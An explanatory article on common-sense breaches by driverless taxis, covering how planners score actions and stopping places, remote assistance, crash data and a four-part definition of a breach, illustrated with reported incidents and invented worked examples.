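# Common-Sense Breaches in Autonomous Vehicles: What They Are and How They Are Found and Corrected

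## How a driverless taxi decides where to drive and where to stop

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself within a limited area with no human driver on board. Passengers hail one with a phone app. Companies in the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates now run robotaxi services for the public. The leading American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet.

A common-sense breach is an action by a driving system that ordinary passengers, knowing what the system could have known, would judge obviously wrong. Raichelgauz's *Autonomous cars need common sense* cites two Waymo recalls of 2026, one because the cars could continue into flooded roads and the other because they could enter closed freeway construction zones. A milder, invented example is a car that lets its passenger out in heavy rain a few metres short of a covered entrance it could easily have reached.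 The same machinery produces both these breaches and millions of uneventful rides, so this section starts with an ordinary trip.

### One trip, from hailing to drop-off

*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) divides a trip into hailing, pick-up, travelling and drop-off. Deng and He interviewed 18 robotaxi users in China and drew on 22 rides of their own.

When a rider enters a destination, the service chooses a car, a route and a pickup point, which may be some way from the rider's door. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which contains the passenger safety plan the company filed with California's Public Utilities Commission, describes an app that warns riders before they book if either end of the trip involves a long walk. Riders can also turn on a setting that minimises walking, even if the car then has to take a longer route. The service therefore balances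 walking distance against driving time before the car sets off.

At pick-up, the car has to choose a specific stretch of kerb at or near the agreed point. If a delivery van is parked there, the car has to find another place to stop that is legal, safe and close enough for the rider to reach. Once stopped, a Waymo car shows the rider's initials on its roof and waits.

During the trip, the system chooses lanes, speeds and gaps in traffic, and changes the route if a road turns out to be closed. The rider can change the destination or press a button to make the car pull over early, but otherwise has little control.

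Finding a place at the kerb is also a problem at drop-off, when the passenger knows exactly which door they want. Waymo says its system picks a spot by weighing the safety of riders and other road users, parking law, ride quality and effects on the neighbourhood such as congestion, but it doesn't say how much each factor counts. A rider who dislikes the result can press "Pull ahead", and the car proposes the next eligible place. In an ordinary taxi, the rider could simply ask the driver. Among the riders Deng and He studied, one of the most noticeable frustrations was inflexibility, both in overcautious driving and in fixed pick-up and drop-off points.

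### Perception, prediction and planning

A driverless taxi makes these decisions using several pieces of software, each of which passes its output to the next. Perception software turns raw sensor readings into a description of the scene. Deng and He note that the main robotaxi companies combine cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) with high-definition maps. The description is something like an annotated list: a cyclist heading north at 15 km/h, a stationary van, a green light, a row of cones. Prediction software estimates where everything on the list will be over the next few seconds. It often produces several possible paths with a probability for each, since a cyclist near a junction might turn or go straight on. The planner then chooses the vehicle's route, movements and stopping place, and a control program converts the chosen path into steering, braking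 and acceleration.

A common way to build a planner is to generate many candidate actions, throw out any that break a hard limit, and score the rest with a cost function. This is a formula that adds up what is bad about each action, so that the planner can pick the one with the lowest total. In its simplest form the cost of an action *a* is

J(a) = w₁c₁(a) + w₂c₂(a) + … + wₙcₙ(a)

Each *c* measures one drawback of an action, such as the risk of a collision or the time lost, and each *w* is the weight given to that drawback. The planner starts the action with the lowest total and repeats the calculation a fraction of a second later with fresh data.

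Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane on a two-way street, while another car approaches from the front. The formula charges 10,000 points times the probability of a collision, 10 points for crossing the centre line and 1 point for each second of delay. (These numbers are invented; real cost functions have many more terms.)

| Candidate action | Collision risk | Centre line | Delay | Total |
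|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the van at once | 1%, or 100 points | 10 | 0 | 110 |
| Let the oncoming car go by, then pass | 0.05%, or 5 points | 10 | 6 | 21 |
| Wait a minute for the van to leave | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The planner lets the oncoming car go by and then passes the van, as a sensible driver would. But small changes can leave the robotaxi stuck behind the van even though the planner's arithmetic is correct. If engineers raise the penalty for crossing the centre line from 10 points to 100, the total for passing after the oncoming car rises to 111, and the robotaxi stays where it is. It also stays there if the perception system mistakes the van for a vehicle queuing at a traffic light. The prediction system then forecasts that the van will move in about five seconds, so the penalty for waiting is only 5 points. Five seconds later, the planner repeats the calculation and gets the same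 answer.

Another important source of common-sense breaches is a consideration that has no term in the formula and so has no effect on the choice. If the van's driver leans out and waves the robotaxi past, a human in the robotaxi's place would understand and go. The planner can use the gesture only if the perception system detects it and the calculation gives it a value.

Newer systems learn much of this from driving data. Engineers may train a neural network on recorded driving to propose the candidate actions, or adjust the weights until the manoeuvres that human drivers chose score best. Some train a single network to turn sensor readings more or less directly into a path. With learning, engineers don't have to think of every term in advance, and a network may well pick up habits nobody would have thought to write down. But errors are harder to trace, because the preferences are spread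 across a very large number of parameters. Recorded driving also contains few examples of rare scenes, where a passenger would most want good judgement.

### The limits of the system, and what happens there

Developers design a driving system for a limited set of roads, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* includes freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks in its California domain, at all speed limits and all hours, and in any rain or fog. It excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road.

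Waymo can narrow these conditions from day to day, for example by keeping cars off certain roads in bad weather. Regulators can too. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026, after its cars had repeatedly driven into active work zones, and the company paused freeway rides in every other market, as Popa reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (2026).

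The categories are coarse, though. A domain that includes all rain permits driving through a storm, but the perception and planning systems must still determine whether the water across the next underpass is shallow enough to cross.

When a car meets conditions outside its domain, or its driving system fails, it should bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it is usually stopped. Waymo chooses where to stop using the same approach as for an ordinary drop-off. A stopped car can still cause harm, for example by blocking a fire engine.

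### What remote staff can and cannot do

Instead of giving up, the car can use remote assistance, in which staff at a distance answer its questions or suggest what it should do. In a filing about the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo said that its cars treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, but may ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go through. After the agent answers, the driving system continues to drive the car. Waymo designs the exchange to take seconds. Agents can also help the car get around an obstruction or make a multi-point turn, and they can play recorded messages to people outside.

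Waymo says its remote assistance workers do not directly control, steer or drive the vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The exception is the Event Response Team, a group in the United States that handles crashes and safety incidents and can move a stopped car. Waymo describes these moves as very slow and very short, for purposes such as getting a car from a freeway lane onto the shoulder.

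Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides. Seventy people can handle that load if the requests are spread out, but during the San Francisco power cut they arrived together. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the company conceded, in a statement quoted in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, that a spike in requests had delayed responses and added to congestion.

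A more basic limit is that the car must initiate the request for advice. If the system misreads a scene and detects no uncertainty, nothing prompts it to send a request. The first person to notice may be the passenger, who can call Waymo's separate Rider Support line from a screen in the car.

Waymo's rules are not a reliable guide to other companies' rules. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about remote assistance and found that safety practices varied significantly.

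### Fleet size and crash record

Waymo had reached 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October and relays a report that the company wants five times as many by the end of 2027. In November, Waymo told Popa's outlet that it was carrying more than half a million passenger trips a week on surface streets alone. At that rate, a mistake made once in 100,000 trips would happen about five times a week.

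Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* found in the summer of 2026 that the state's other robotaxi permit holders were still running pilots, in which they may not charge fares. China has services on a scale comparable to Waymo's. Deng and He report that Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu, had provided a total of 17 million rides by November 2025.

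In June, Waymo (2026) published an analysis of more than 220 million driverless miles, driven through the end of March. It has since extended the count through June 2026, to 271.3 million miles. Over those 271.3 million miles, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, or 0.67 per million miles against 3.77 for humans. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

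Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and mileage in the places where it operates. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most and raises the injury count to account for unreported crashes. The human rate covers everyone driving on those roads, including drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault and leaves out freeways, where Waymo has since had problems with its regulator.

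Comparing other operators in the same way is difficult because calculating a crash rate requires knowing the miles driven. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, explains that companies must report crashes but not their mileage. Waymo reports its driverless mileage voluntarily.

Even an excellent crash rate is weak evidence that a car avoids common-sense breaches, because a car can leave its passenger on the wrong side of a construction fence, or block an ambulance, without crashing. Breaches that do end in a crash may be too rare to shift an average over hundreds of millions of mostly ordinary miles. This is one reason Raichelgauz, whose company Autobrains has a commercial interest in the matter, wants the industry to measure common sense directly.

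## What makes an action a breach of common sense

Raichelgauz wants the industry to measure common sense, but somebody first has to define which actions lack it. In the case of the passenger let out in the rain, nobody gets hurt and the car breaks no law, yet most people would see at once that it had done something silly.

### The rain case and its four conditions

Suppose a robotaxi arrives at a hotel in heavy rain. A canopy covers the entrance, with a free and legal stopping place beneath it. The car stops 12 metres short, beside open pavement, and the passenger gets soaked. A planner could well choose that spot if its cost function counted the seconds saved by stopping early and had no term for rain. This invented stop has all four features of a common-sense breach:

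1. Ordinary passengers would agree that the car stopped in the wrong place.
2. The relevant facts were available to the vehicle. Its sensors could detect the rain, and its cameras or map could show the canopy and the free space.
3. A better action was open to it, namely driving another 12 metres.
4. That better action was legal and cheap. It would have taken about five seconds.

A real ride in Phoenix appears to meet all four conditions. Mike Johns was on his way to the airport when his Waymo circled a car park at least eight times, according to The Star's *Tech worker says his self-driving Waymo kept going round in circles* (2025). The system had his destination and a record of its own path, which was enough to detect the loop. Even if it couldn't find a way out, it could have stopped in the car park after the second lap and requested help from remote staff.

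Each condition is needed. If passengers didn't have to agree, any wish would count. A guest who wants a cigarette before checking in may prefer the open pavement, so the same stop would be a breach for one passenger and good service for the next. People do share some judgements about driving. Fortune (2024) reported that residents of Wuhan nicknamed Baidu's robotaxis "silly radishes", a play on the service's Chinese name, because the cars were slow and didn't always react as a human would. The nickname is weak evidence of agreement, though, since people in the city were also worried about taxi drivers' jobs.

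The facts that make an action a breach must have been available to the vehicle, or it would be blamed for bad luck. Suppose a hotel locked its front door ten minutes ago because of a leak, and guests now have to walk round to the side. A car that stops under the canopy has picked the wrong place, but nobody with only the information available to the car would call the choice foolish. "Available" has to cover more than what the software actually worked out, because otherwise a developer could eliminate breaches by making the software ignore much of the sensor data. A fair reading includes everything in the sensor data, maps and messages, plus anything the car could have obtained by asking the passenger.

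The requirement that a better action was available matters most where a service gives its cars few options. Baidu's Apollo Go picks up passengers in Wuhan only at a limited number of fixed points, and apparently drops them off the same way, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Some addresses inside the service area are nearly two kilometres from a pickup point. If the point nearest the hotel is out in the open, a car that stops there has done the best it can, even though the passenger still gets wet. The fault lies with whoever chose the stopping points, so rewriting the planner wouldn't help.

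Without a limit on how inconvenient the alternative can be, almost every trip would contain a breach, because there is nearly always a drier doorway or a faster route. If reaching the canopy meant ten minutes in a one-way system, many passengers would rather get wet. Without the requirement that the alternative be legal, the car would have to stop in a fire lane whenever that kept someone dry. The legal requirement is the hardest of these to defend, since sensible drivers sometimes break rules.

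### What people confuse with a breach

A crash is neither necessary nor sufficient for a breach of common sense. In 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. According to TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems*, the robotaxi dragged the person roughly 20 feet (6 metres) because its system failed to recognise that someone was caught in the wheels. A careful human driver might also have hit a person who suddenly landed in front of the car, so the collision itself may not have been a breach. But if the system had enough evidence that it had hit a person, the obvious thing to do was stay put, and dragging them was a breach.

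Only some traffic violations are also breaches of common sense. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that in September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, pulled over a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it. The turn was illegal, but many passengers wouldn't have minded it on a quiet road at night. Other violations look foolish as well as illegal. A member of the public quoted in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) complained of a driverless car that went round a fire engine and parked in a bus stop, although the road ahead was clear.

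In a sensor error, the vehicle lacks information it needs. Fortune (2023) reported that five Waymo vehicles had become disoriented in San Francisco fog, stopped and blocked traffic. If their sensors couldn't make out the road, driving on would have been worse than stopping. The cars may still have stopped in a bad place, but that decision should be judged separately.

An unpleasant ride isn't strong evidence of a breach either. *Baidu's Robotaxi Service Gathers Steam in Wuhan With Low Prices Amid Challenges* (Zhang and Zhou, 2024) describes a 12-kilometre Apollo Go trip as smooth overall despite three emergency brakes. Any of the three may have been the right response to somebody stepping into the road. The hotel guest may have had a smooth ride until the door opened, so a comfortable ride doesn't rule out a breach.

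Much of what remains is personal preference. A writer for Lawfare found Waymo a "very prissy driver" because it came to a complete stop at every stop sign, but other people want exactly that. Acting against some preferences becomes a breach when the circumstances change. Jennifer Jeffries, a frequent rider whom Bindley interviewed, dislikes it when a Waymo waits across the street from the address she entered. This is a small annoyance on a quiet street, but most people would agree with her if the road had six lanes and there was free kerb outside her door.

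### What AI researchers mean by common sense

In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, the computer scientists Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque (2021) describe common sense as the ability to make "effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" to reach ordinary practical goals. Their definition emphasizes using knowledge, whereas researchers mostly tried to supply it for decades after John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote about programs with common sense in 1958. The longest-running project, Cyc, collected millions of facts too obvious for people to write down, such as that the dead stay dead. By 2019 it also had more than 1,100 modules for drawing conclusions from them.

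Brachman and Levesque compare such systems to calculators. A person supplies the question, presses the button and decides what to do with the answer. Someone who tells a friend to use a little common sense wants the friend to let what they already know change what they do next, not just to recall a fact.

Their verdict that no AI system had much general common sense is dated, since current language models easily handle Cyc-style everyday questions. The distinction between having knowledge and using it is still useful. A driving system might well contain the information that people dislike getting soaked, but the hotel guest will still get wet if that information doesn't influence where the car stops.

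Brachman and Levesque also describe when common sense comes into play. Much of daily life, including an uneventful drive to work, is routine. When something odd happens, people look for a quick and plausible explanation in past experience, and they think harder only if that fails. A system that is highly skilled at the routine part but has nothing to fall back on is brittle, meaning that it fails just outside its expertise. In *Machines like Us*, Brachman and Levesque imagine a self-driving car that waits indefinitely at a traffic light stuck on red. Something similar happened at a working light, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. Two Waymos stayed put when the light turned green, and a woman stuck behind them called the police after 50 minutes.

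Odd events are individually rare but collectively common. Brachman, interviewed in TechTarget's *How common is commonsense AI?*, says a commuter probably sees something completely new almost every day. Levesque's favourite example is a squirrel at the roadside holding a thimble. Engineers can't write a rule for every such event, and most drivers don't need one.

In California in 2026, a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling road block, in which a highway patrol officer slows traffic by switching on the patrol car's lights and weaving across all the lanes. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting one as a newcomer to the state. Hogan didn't know what it was, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car on the reasonable guess that an officer driving that way didn't want to be overtaken. No traffic sign gives that instruction, so a driver has to work it out from what police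 cars are for.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between physical safety and semantic safety. Physical safety means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of dangerous physical states, such as collisions. Engineers can define these states mathematically and sometimes prove that a controller will avoid them. Semantic safety depends on what things mean. A robot may be able to hand a whole blueberry to a one-year-old without dropping it or bumping into anyone, but it still shouldn't, because the child may choke. The robot can't learn this from the geometry of the scene, and nobody could list every such fact.

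Sinha and colleagues write mainly about household robots, but the distinction also applies to cars. The Waymo behind the road block could have passed the police car without touching it. The hotel guest who got soaked had stepped out of a neatly parked car. A planner that checks only whether an action is feasible and collision-free would allow both maneuvers.

### Three hard cases

Tech Brew's *In San Francisco, robotaxis navigate more than just steep streets* describes a reporter's Waymo ride home from a San Francisco conference centre in June 2023. At Golden Gate Park, the car made four left turns instead of turning right towards the reporter's apartment. During one of them it cut across a line of vehicles that had slowed for a pedestrian, and it was still turning when they set off again. People honked. Aman Nalavade, a product manager at Waymo, couldn't say exactly why the car had gone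 that way, but said that routes depend on a range of criteria, including traffic and the side of the road on which the rider wants to get out.

On a regular street grid, three left turns point a car in the same direction as one right turn. A fourth suggests another purpose, perhaps reaching a particular side of the street. Whether the detour was a breach depends on the reason for it. If a closure or a long queue ruled out the right turn, a passenger who knew about it would not object. If the reason was a poorly chosen weight in the routing software, a better route was open, legal and easy, and the car should have taken it. The rider couldn't tell which reason applied. The turn across the slowed traffic is easier to judge. On the reporter's account, it was a breach whatever the reason for the route, because the pedestrian and the waiting cars were in plain view, the cars were obviously going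 to move again, and waiting for a proper gap would have taken a few seconds.

Dan Avedikian, a music teacher, was riding through San Francisco in a Waymo when it signaled left at a junction and then didn't turn. He says in Michigan Public's *Why does it feel so weird to ride in a driverless car?* that he does the same kind of thing all the time, but he had expected a robot to be perfect.

His shrug doesn't quite settle the matter, because a false signal that doesn't affect the passenger may still mislead a driver waiting to pull out of a side street. The action should be judged as passengers would judge it if they knew who else was at the junction. If nobody was around, the signal was a harmless slip. If the system had just detected an obstruction and changed its route, giving up the turn was sensible. If other people were waiting and the system had no such reason, it was still a breach,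 though a small one, because the system could easily have switched off the indicator. Sinha and colleagues call motion "predictable" when it matches what people expect from a known intention. They also point out that a robot can feel unsafe without causing any harm, though here a lack of predictability can cause harm too.

The third car made a long detour to stay within the law. In December 2018, a Waymo passenger in Phoenix, whom Futurism calls Carl, watched his car drive past his destination. An employee sat at the wheel in case of trouble, as was then normal. The destination was on the right, but the car was in the left lane with no obvious gap to move into. It went on for a quarter of a mile (400 metres), made a legal U-turn and used a protected left turn to reach the stop. If it came back the same distance, the detour added about 800 metres.

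Even a detour of a full kilometre would take a minute and a half at 40 km/h, plus any waiting at lights. Most passengers would accept that over a forced lane change or an illegal U-turn, so the detour was reasonable. Any mistake probably came earlier. Carl complained that the car never signalled for a gap, although Waymo said that its cars regularly slow down and signal before changing lanes. The side of the road the car needed was also known from the start. If traffic allowed, the car could have moved over several streets sooner, legally and with almost no delay. A trip can therefore include a sensible U-turn that was necessary only because of a breach half a kilometre earlier.

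### When breaking a rule is the sensible thing to do

Obeying the law had little downside in the case of Carl's car, but sometimes the downside is greater. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They showed each specialist a video of an automated car coming up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting. A solid double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty for the moment, and there is no passing zone in sight.

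The researchers asked what would happen next. Some of the experts distinguished between what the car *will* do and what it *should* do, and the two answers differed greatly. Experts who predicted that the car would stay behind the cyclist mostly said that its programming makes it obey traffic law and that overtaking is risky. Only one of the 18 experts said that it *should* stay behind, and that expert was the only one with a background in the legal side of automated driving.

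Several others said that the car should cross the line. They thought that crawling behind the bicycle would disrupt traffic, frustrate the passenger and stress the cyclist. One expert thought that human drivers would find it "stupid" not to overtake when the opposite lane was empty. Another argued more generally that a car that insisted on zero risk might never move.

The experts were flexible about traffic rules only within limits. One wanted cars to keep up with surrounding traffic, even above the speed limit if driving slower would be more dangerous, but also wanted them to follow the rules at roundabouts where local drivers ignore them. Suryana and colleagues derived an order of priority from the interviews as a whole. Safety always comes first. Cars should obey the law by default, but may depart from it in carefully limited ways when obeying it would defeat a more important goal.

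This is decent evidence that specialists don't equate good driving with lawful driving, but weak evidence about how far a robotaxi should depart from the law. The sample was small, and the researchers asked for predictions, so only some experts volunteered opinions about what the car should do. Some assumed that a human driver could take over and overtake, which isn't possible in a robotaxi. The experts also disagreed about the law. One said that in Britain a driver may pass a cyclist travelling below 10 mph in this situation. If so, overtaking wouldn't break any rule.

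Waymo has reached a similar position in practice. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, told Bindley that its cars respect the rules of the road but that the rules can conflict. For example, drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but behind a stopped delivery truck they can't follow both rules. A human drives around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same. Ludwick describes such choices as common-sense decisions that involve trade-offs. The company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because passive cars get in everyone's way.

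Some riders are pleased with Waymo's assertive driving. Jeffries used to avoid taking Waymos downtown, and once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. She now finds that Waymos manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver. But Marc Schreiber, who was walking in a crosswalk, was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. Cossette Drossler, another San Franciscan, rolls through stop signs herself when she thinks it's safe, but doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when it is. Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. Riders get most of the benefit of assertive driving, but people outside the car bear part of the risk, which a definition of common sense based only on passengers' convenience would leave out.

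Ludwick's argument is persuasive for the delivery truck, but it doesn't cover the U-turn in San Bruno, where the car could have gone straight on. Ludwick declined to discuss particular incidents. Scale also matters because, as Suryana and colleagues note, human drivers settle these questions case by case, while developers of automated vehicles have to settle them for every vehicle at once. An exception that is harmless when one attentive person makes it on an empty road may be less so when thousands of cars apply it, some of them with an obstructed view.

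Refusing to bend any rule is also a problem. Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, describe a car that blocks the lane while it waits for a pedestrian. A human driver behind it may swerve slightly out of the lane to get past, typically after making eye contact with other people. Stefik and Price argue that automated cars need the judgement to do the same. A car can also obey every law and still drive badly. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a simulated car that followed only the legally binding rules and ignored the advisory ones, which describe what a driver "should" do. It failed to return to its own lane after overtaking. It also turned in front of oncoming traffic at a junction, where a version that followed the advisory rules as well waited for a gap.

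The legal condition therefore needs a small amendment. When every available action breaks some rule, as behind the delivery truck, legality can't be used to choose between them, and a car that waits ten minutes despite a clear way round commits a breach. When staying put is lawful and only the better option is illegal, as with the cyclist, the case is better described as disputed. Many people would want the car to overtake, but a company that won't program its cars to break the law isn't obviously foolish.

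### Objections

A sceptic might say that the term "common sense" labels a failure without explaining it. Brachman and Levesque concede that nobody has sufficiently explained what common sense is. They also write that self-driving cars can have fatal consequences "largely because they have no common sense", which comes close to the circular claim that the cars act foolishly because they are foolish.

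The sceptic is right that the term explains very little. The car at the hotel might have stopped short because its cost function ignores rain, or because its map didn't include the canopy. These faults need different repairs, and knowing that the stop was a breach doesn't help an engineer choose between them. But the four conditions are meant to sort actions, which they can do before anyone knows the cause. They identify events that ought to be investigated but would never appear in a crash count, such as the laps of the car park.

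Stefik and Price offer a partial explanation. They trace the failures of automated cars to weaknesses in making appropriate decisions in uncommon situations and in understanding people and their goals. The rolling road block involves both weaknesses, but the hotel stop involves only the second, because rain is common.

Another objection is that passengers disagree with each other and don't know what the car knows. Disagreement isn't a problem, because the definition doesn't have to cover every action, and complete stops at stop signs can remain a matter of taste. Someone still has to decide how much agreement is enough, and any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. Requiring nine passengers in ten to agree would exclude many real annoyances, while requiring only six in ten would include many complaints that are matters of preference.

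The lack of information is a bigger problem. One could show people a record of what the sensors detected and which alternatives were available before asking their opinion, but the company holds that record. Tech Brew's reporter asked Waymo about the four left turns and didn't find out the reason for them. A passenger's complaint is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it often can't show on its own that there was a breach.

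Human drivers often do foolish things too, and a human taxi driver who stopped 12 metres short of the canopy would be guilty of the same lapse. The standard comes from people's judgement, which is often better than their driving. Similarly, Suryana and colleagues describe guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe that compare automated vehicles in dangerous situations with a "competent and careful" human driver, a higher standard than the average driver.

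Human drivers' mistakes matter when deciding whether robotaxis are worth having. A city might sensibly accept some baffling detours in exchange for far fewer injuries, but that is no reason to leave a known breach uncorrected. Human mistakes are also less uniform. If one driver misreads a rolling road block, the next may well get it right, whereas cars running the same software are likely to repeat the error until engineers change the software. Even so, passengers may judge robotaxis more harshly than they judge people. Nidhi Kalra, who studies driverless cars at the research organisation RAND, told NPR that the companies had created passengers' expectations themselves by promising a safe and easy ride.

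## Picking up and dropping off passengers in the wrong place

A robotaxi can drive to the exact point its passenger requested and still stop in the wrong place. Passengers enter an address or place a pin, but they want to get through a door, or to board without stepping into traffic. Few people spell this out, because a human driver would work it out. A planner that scores stops only by their distance from the pin can rate a stop behind a fence as highly as one beside the right door.

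*No front seat occupants; adventures in autonomous ride services*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2022), describes an early example from San Francisco. On the night of 26 May 2022, Brooks and a colleague took three rides with Cruise, which has since stopped running robotaxis. For the third ride, the car went round the block and stopped on the east side of Polk Street, where the app had said it would. Because of construction at that spot, a temporary walkway of scaffolding and wood in the parking lane had replaced the pavement, and it had no way out to the road.

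The car waited in the traffic lane, about 9 metres south of the empty parking space where Brooks and the colleague were standing. They waved as they would to an Uber driver, but the car didn't respond, so they walked along the traffic lane to reach it. Brooks writes that even "the most taciturn taxi driver" would not have made this mistake.

The stop looks like a common-sense breach. Most passengers would agree that it was wrong, and the car could have stopped legally in the empty parking space a few seconds away. The main doubt is whether the sensors could establish that the walkway had no opening. Even if they couldn't, two people waving from a parking space were a strong hint. Brooks suggested adding temporary construction to the maps, which would help once a person or another car in the fleet had recorded the walkway.

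### How software chooses a stopping place

Operators say little about how their software chooses between stops, but patents describe how it could work. *Selecting vehicle locations*, a Waymo patent (Herbach and Fairfield, 2020), applies the planner's usual method of filtering and scoring candidates to stopping places. The candidates are points around the preferred location, usually the one the passenger requested, including points across the street. The software removes those in no-parking zones or beside fire hydrants, and can also remove those that would make the passenger cross a road against their wishes. It then scores the rest by the routing cost of reaching each one.

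Herbach and Fairfield wanted to avoid always stopping as close as possible to the requested point, which can be inefficient because it can send a car round the block or into a U-turn. They therefore score candidate stopping places mainly by the distance and time the car needs to reach them and any difficult manoeuvres on the way. They account for the passenger's convenience mostly by filtering out unsuitable candidates, such as those farther away than the passenger is willing to walk. Weather does not appear in the patent's claims.

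Another early design accounted for barriers. Fortune (2017) reported on a Google patent for a catalogue of predetermined meeting areas, which a car could use when construction or emergency vehicles made stopping difficult. HotHardware's *Google Self-Driving Taxi Service Could Rival Uber And Lyft* quotes a passage in which the scoring measures the walk rather than the straight-line distance, so it can reject a nearby place on a highway in favour of one that is farther away but easier to reach on foot.

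Waymo already has much of the data needed for such a score. In an account of its accessibility features, Waymo (2022) describes walking directions that use information about pavements, crossings and terrain to guide riders to the car. A planner could use the same information to detect when the shortest line from a stop to a door runs through a fence.

A later patent application, *Arranging trips for autonomous vehicles based on weather conditions* (2022), includes rain. The software considers stopping places within about 50 metres of the requested point, which may be as little as a metre apart. It gives each one a cost:

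location cost = walking time × walking weight + other weighted costs

The other factors include inconvenience to other road users, the car's arrival time, hills, traffic, and how long the car can wait. A stored table links each kind of weather to a change in the weights. In rain, the software can raise the weight on walking so that nearer stops rank higher. It can also reduce the penalty for inconveniencing other people, which makes double-parking more likely.

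Software that takes account of rain can still choose a poor place to stop. In one of the application's examples, rain leads the software to prefer a parking space farther from the requested point because the car can wait there longer. That may suit a rider who wants to stay indoors until the rain eases before being picked up, but at a drop-off the passenger would have to walk farther in the rain, with no benefit unless they wanted to wait in the car until it eased.

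In *Passenger walking points in pick-up/drop-off zones*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022) also consider the chance that a stopping zone will be free when the car arrives, and whether the passenger is able and willing to walk, given the weather or a physical limitation. *Updating a pick-up or drop-off location for a passenger* (2023) also accounts for shelter. Its design can score a stop lower if it exposes the passenger to bad weather and higher if it protects them, and the map can include rain shelters, fences and concrete medians.

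Engineers have therefore described ways to score weather, shelter and barriers. But a patent is poor evidence of what a car on the road does, since companies patent many ideas they never use.

### The hotel stop in numbers

The invented hotel drop-off shows how much difference one missing term can make. Suppose the map places the hotel's pin on the street between two legal stopping places. Stop A is 2 metres from the pin and leaves the passenger with a 12-metre walk in the open. Stop B is under the canopy, 10 metres from the pin in the other direction. It takes 4 seconds longer to reach, and a car standing there gets in the way of other guests, for which the formula adds a blocking penalty of 3 points. The planner uses this cost function, whose numbers are also invented:

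cost = metres from the pin + extra seconds + blocking penalty + 2 × metres walked uncovered in rain

| | Distance from pin | Extra time | Blocking penalty | Total in dry weather | Rain term | Total in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop A, in the open | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 24 | 26 |
| Stop B, under the canopy | 10 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 0 | 17 |

In dry weather, stop A scores 2 points and stop B scores 17, so the car picks stop A, which has the lower score. Few passengers would object to the 12-metre walk. In rain, the uncovered walk adds 24 points to stop A, bringing it to 26, so the car picks stop B. If engineers leave out the rain term, the scores don't change in rain, and the car always picks stop A.

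A fault like this is hard for the company to find in its own data. The perception system may have detected the rain and the canopy correctly, and the planner's arithmetic is right. The trip record shows a stop 2 metres from the pin, which looks like an excellent drop-off.

A rain term changes the choice of stop only if its weight is high enough. Stop A starts with a 15-point advantage, so over 12 metres the term has to exceed 1.25 points per metre. At 1 point per metre, stop A would score 14 and still win, since the lower score wins. The other weights matter just as much. If the blocking penalty at the canopy rose from 3 points to 13, stop B would score 27 and the car would go back to stop A. That might be right when other guests' cars have filled the driveway, but it would be silly when the driveway is empty. A flat rate per metre also penalises drizzle as heavily as a cloudburst, so a better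 term would grow with the rainfall.

Moving the pin to the entrance under the canopy would solve this case without a rain term. Stop A would then be 12 metres away and score 12 points in dry weather. Stop B would score 7, for the extra time and the blocking penalty, and its lower score would win in any weather. Some apparent failures of judgement may therefore be errors in the map. But a better pin wouldn't help at a building whose main door is in the open and whose only covered entrance is round the side, because the better stop there depends on the weather.

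### What the software has to detect

The rain term works only if the system detects rain, recognises the canopy as shelter and determines that the car is allowed to stop under it.

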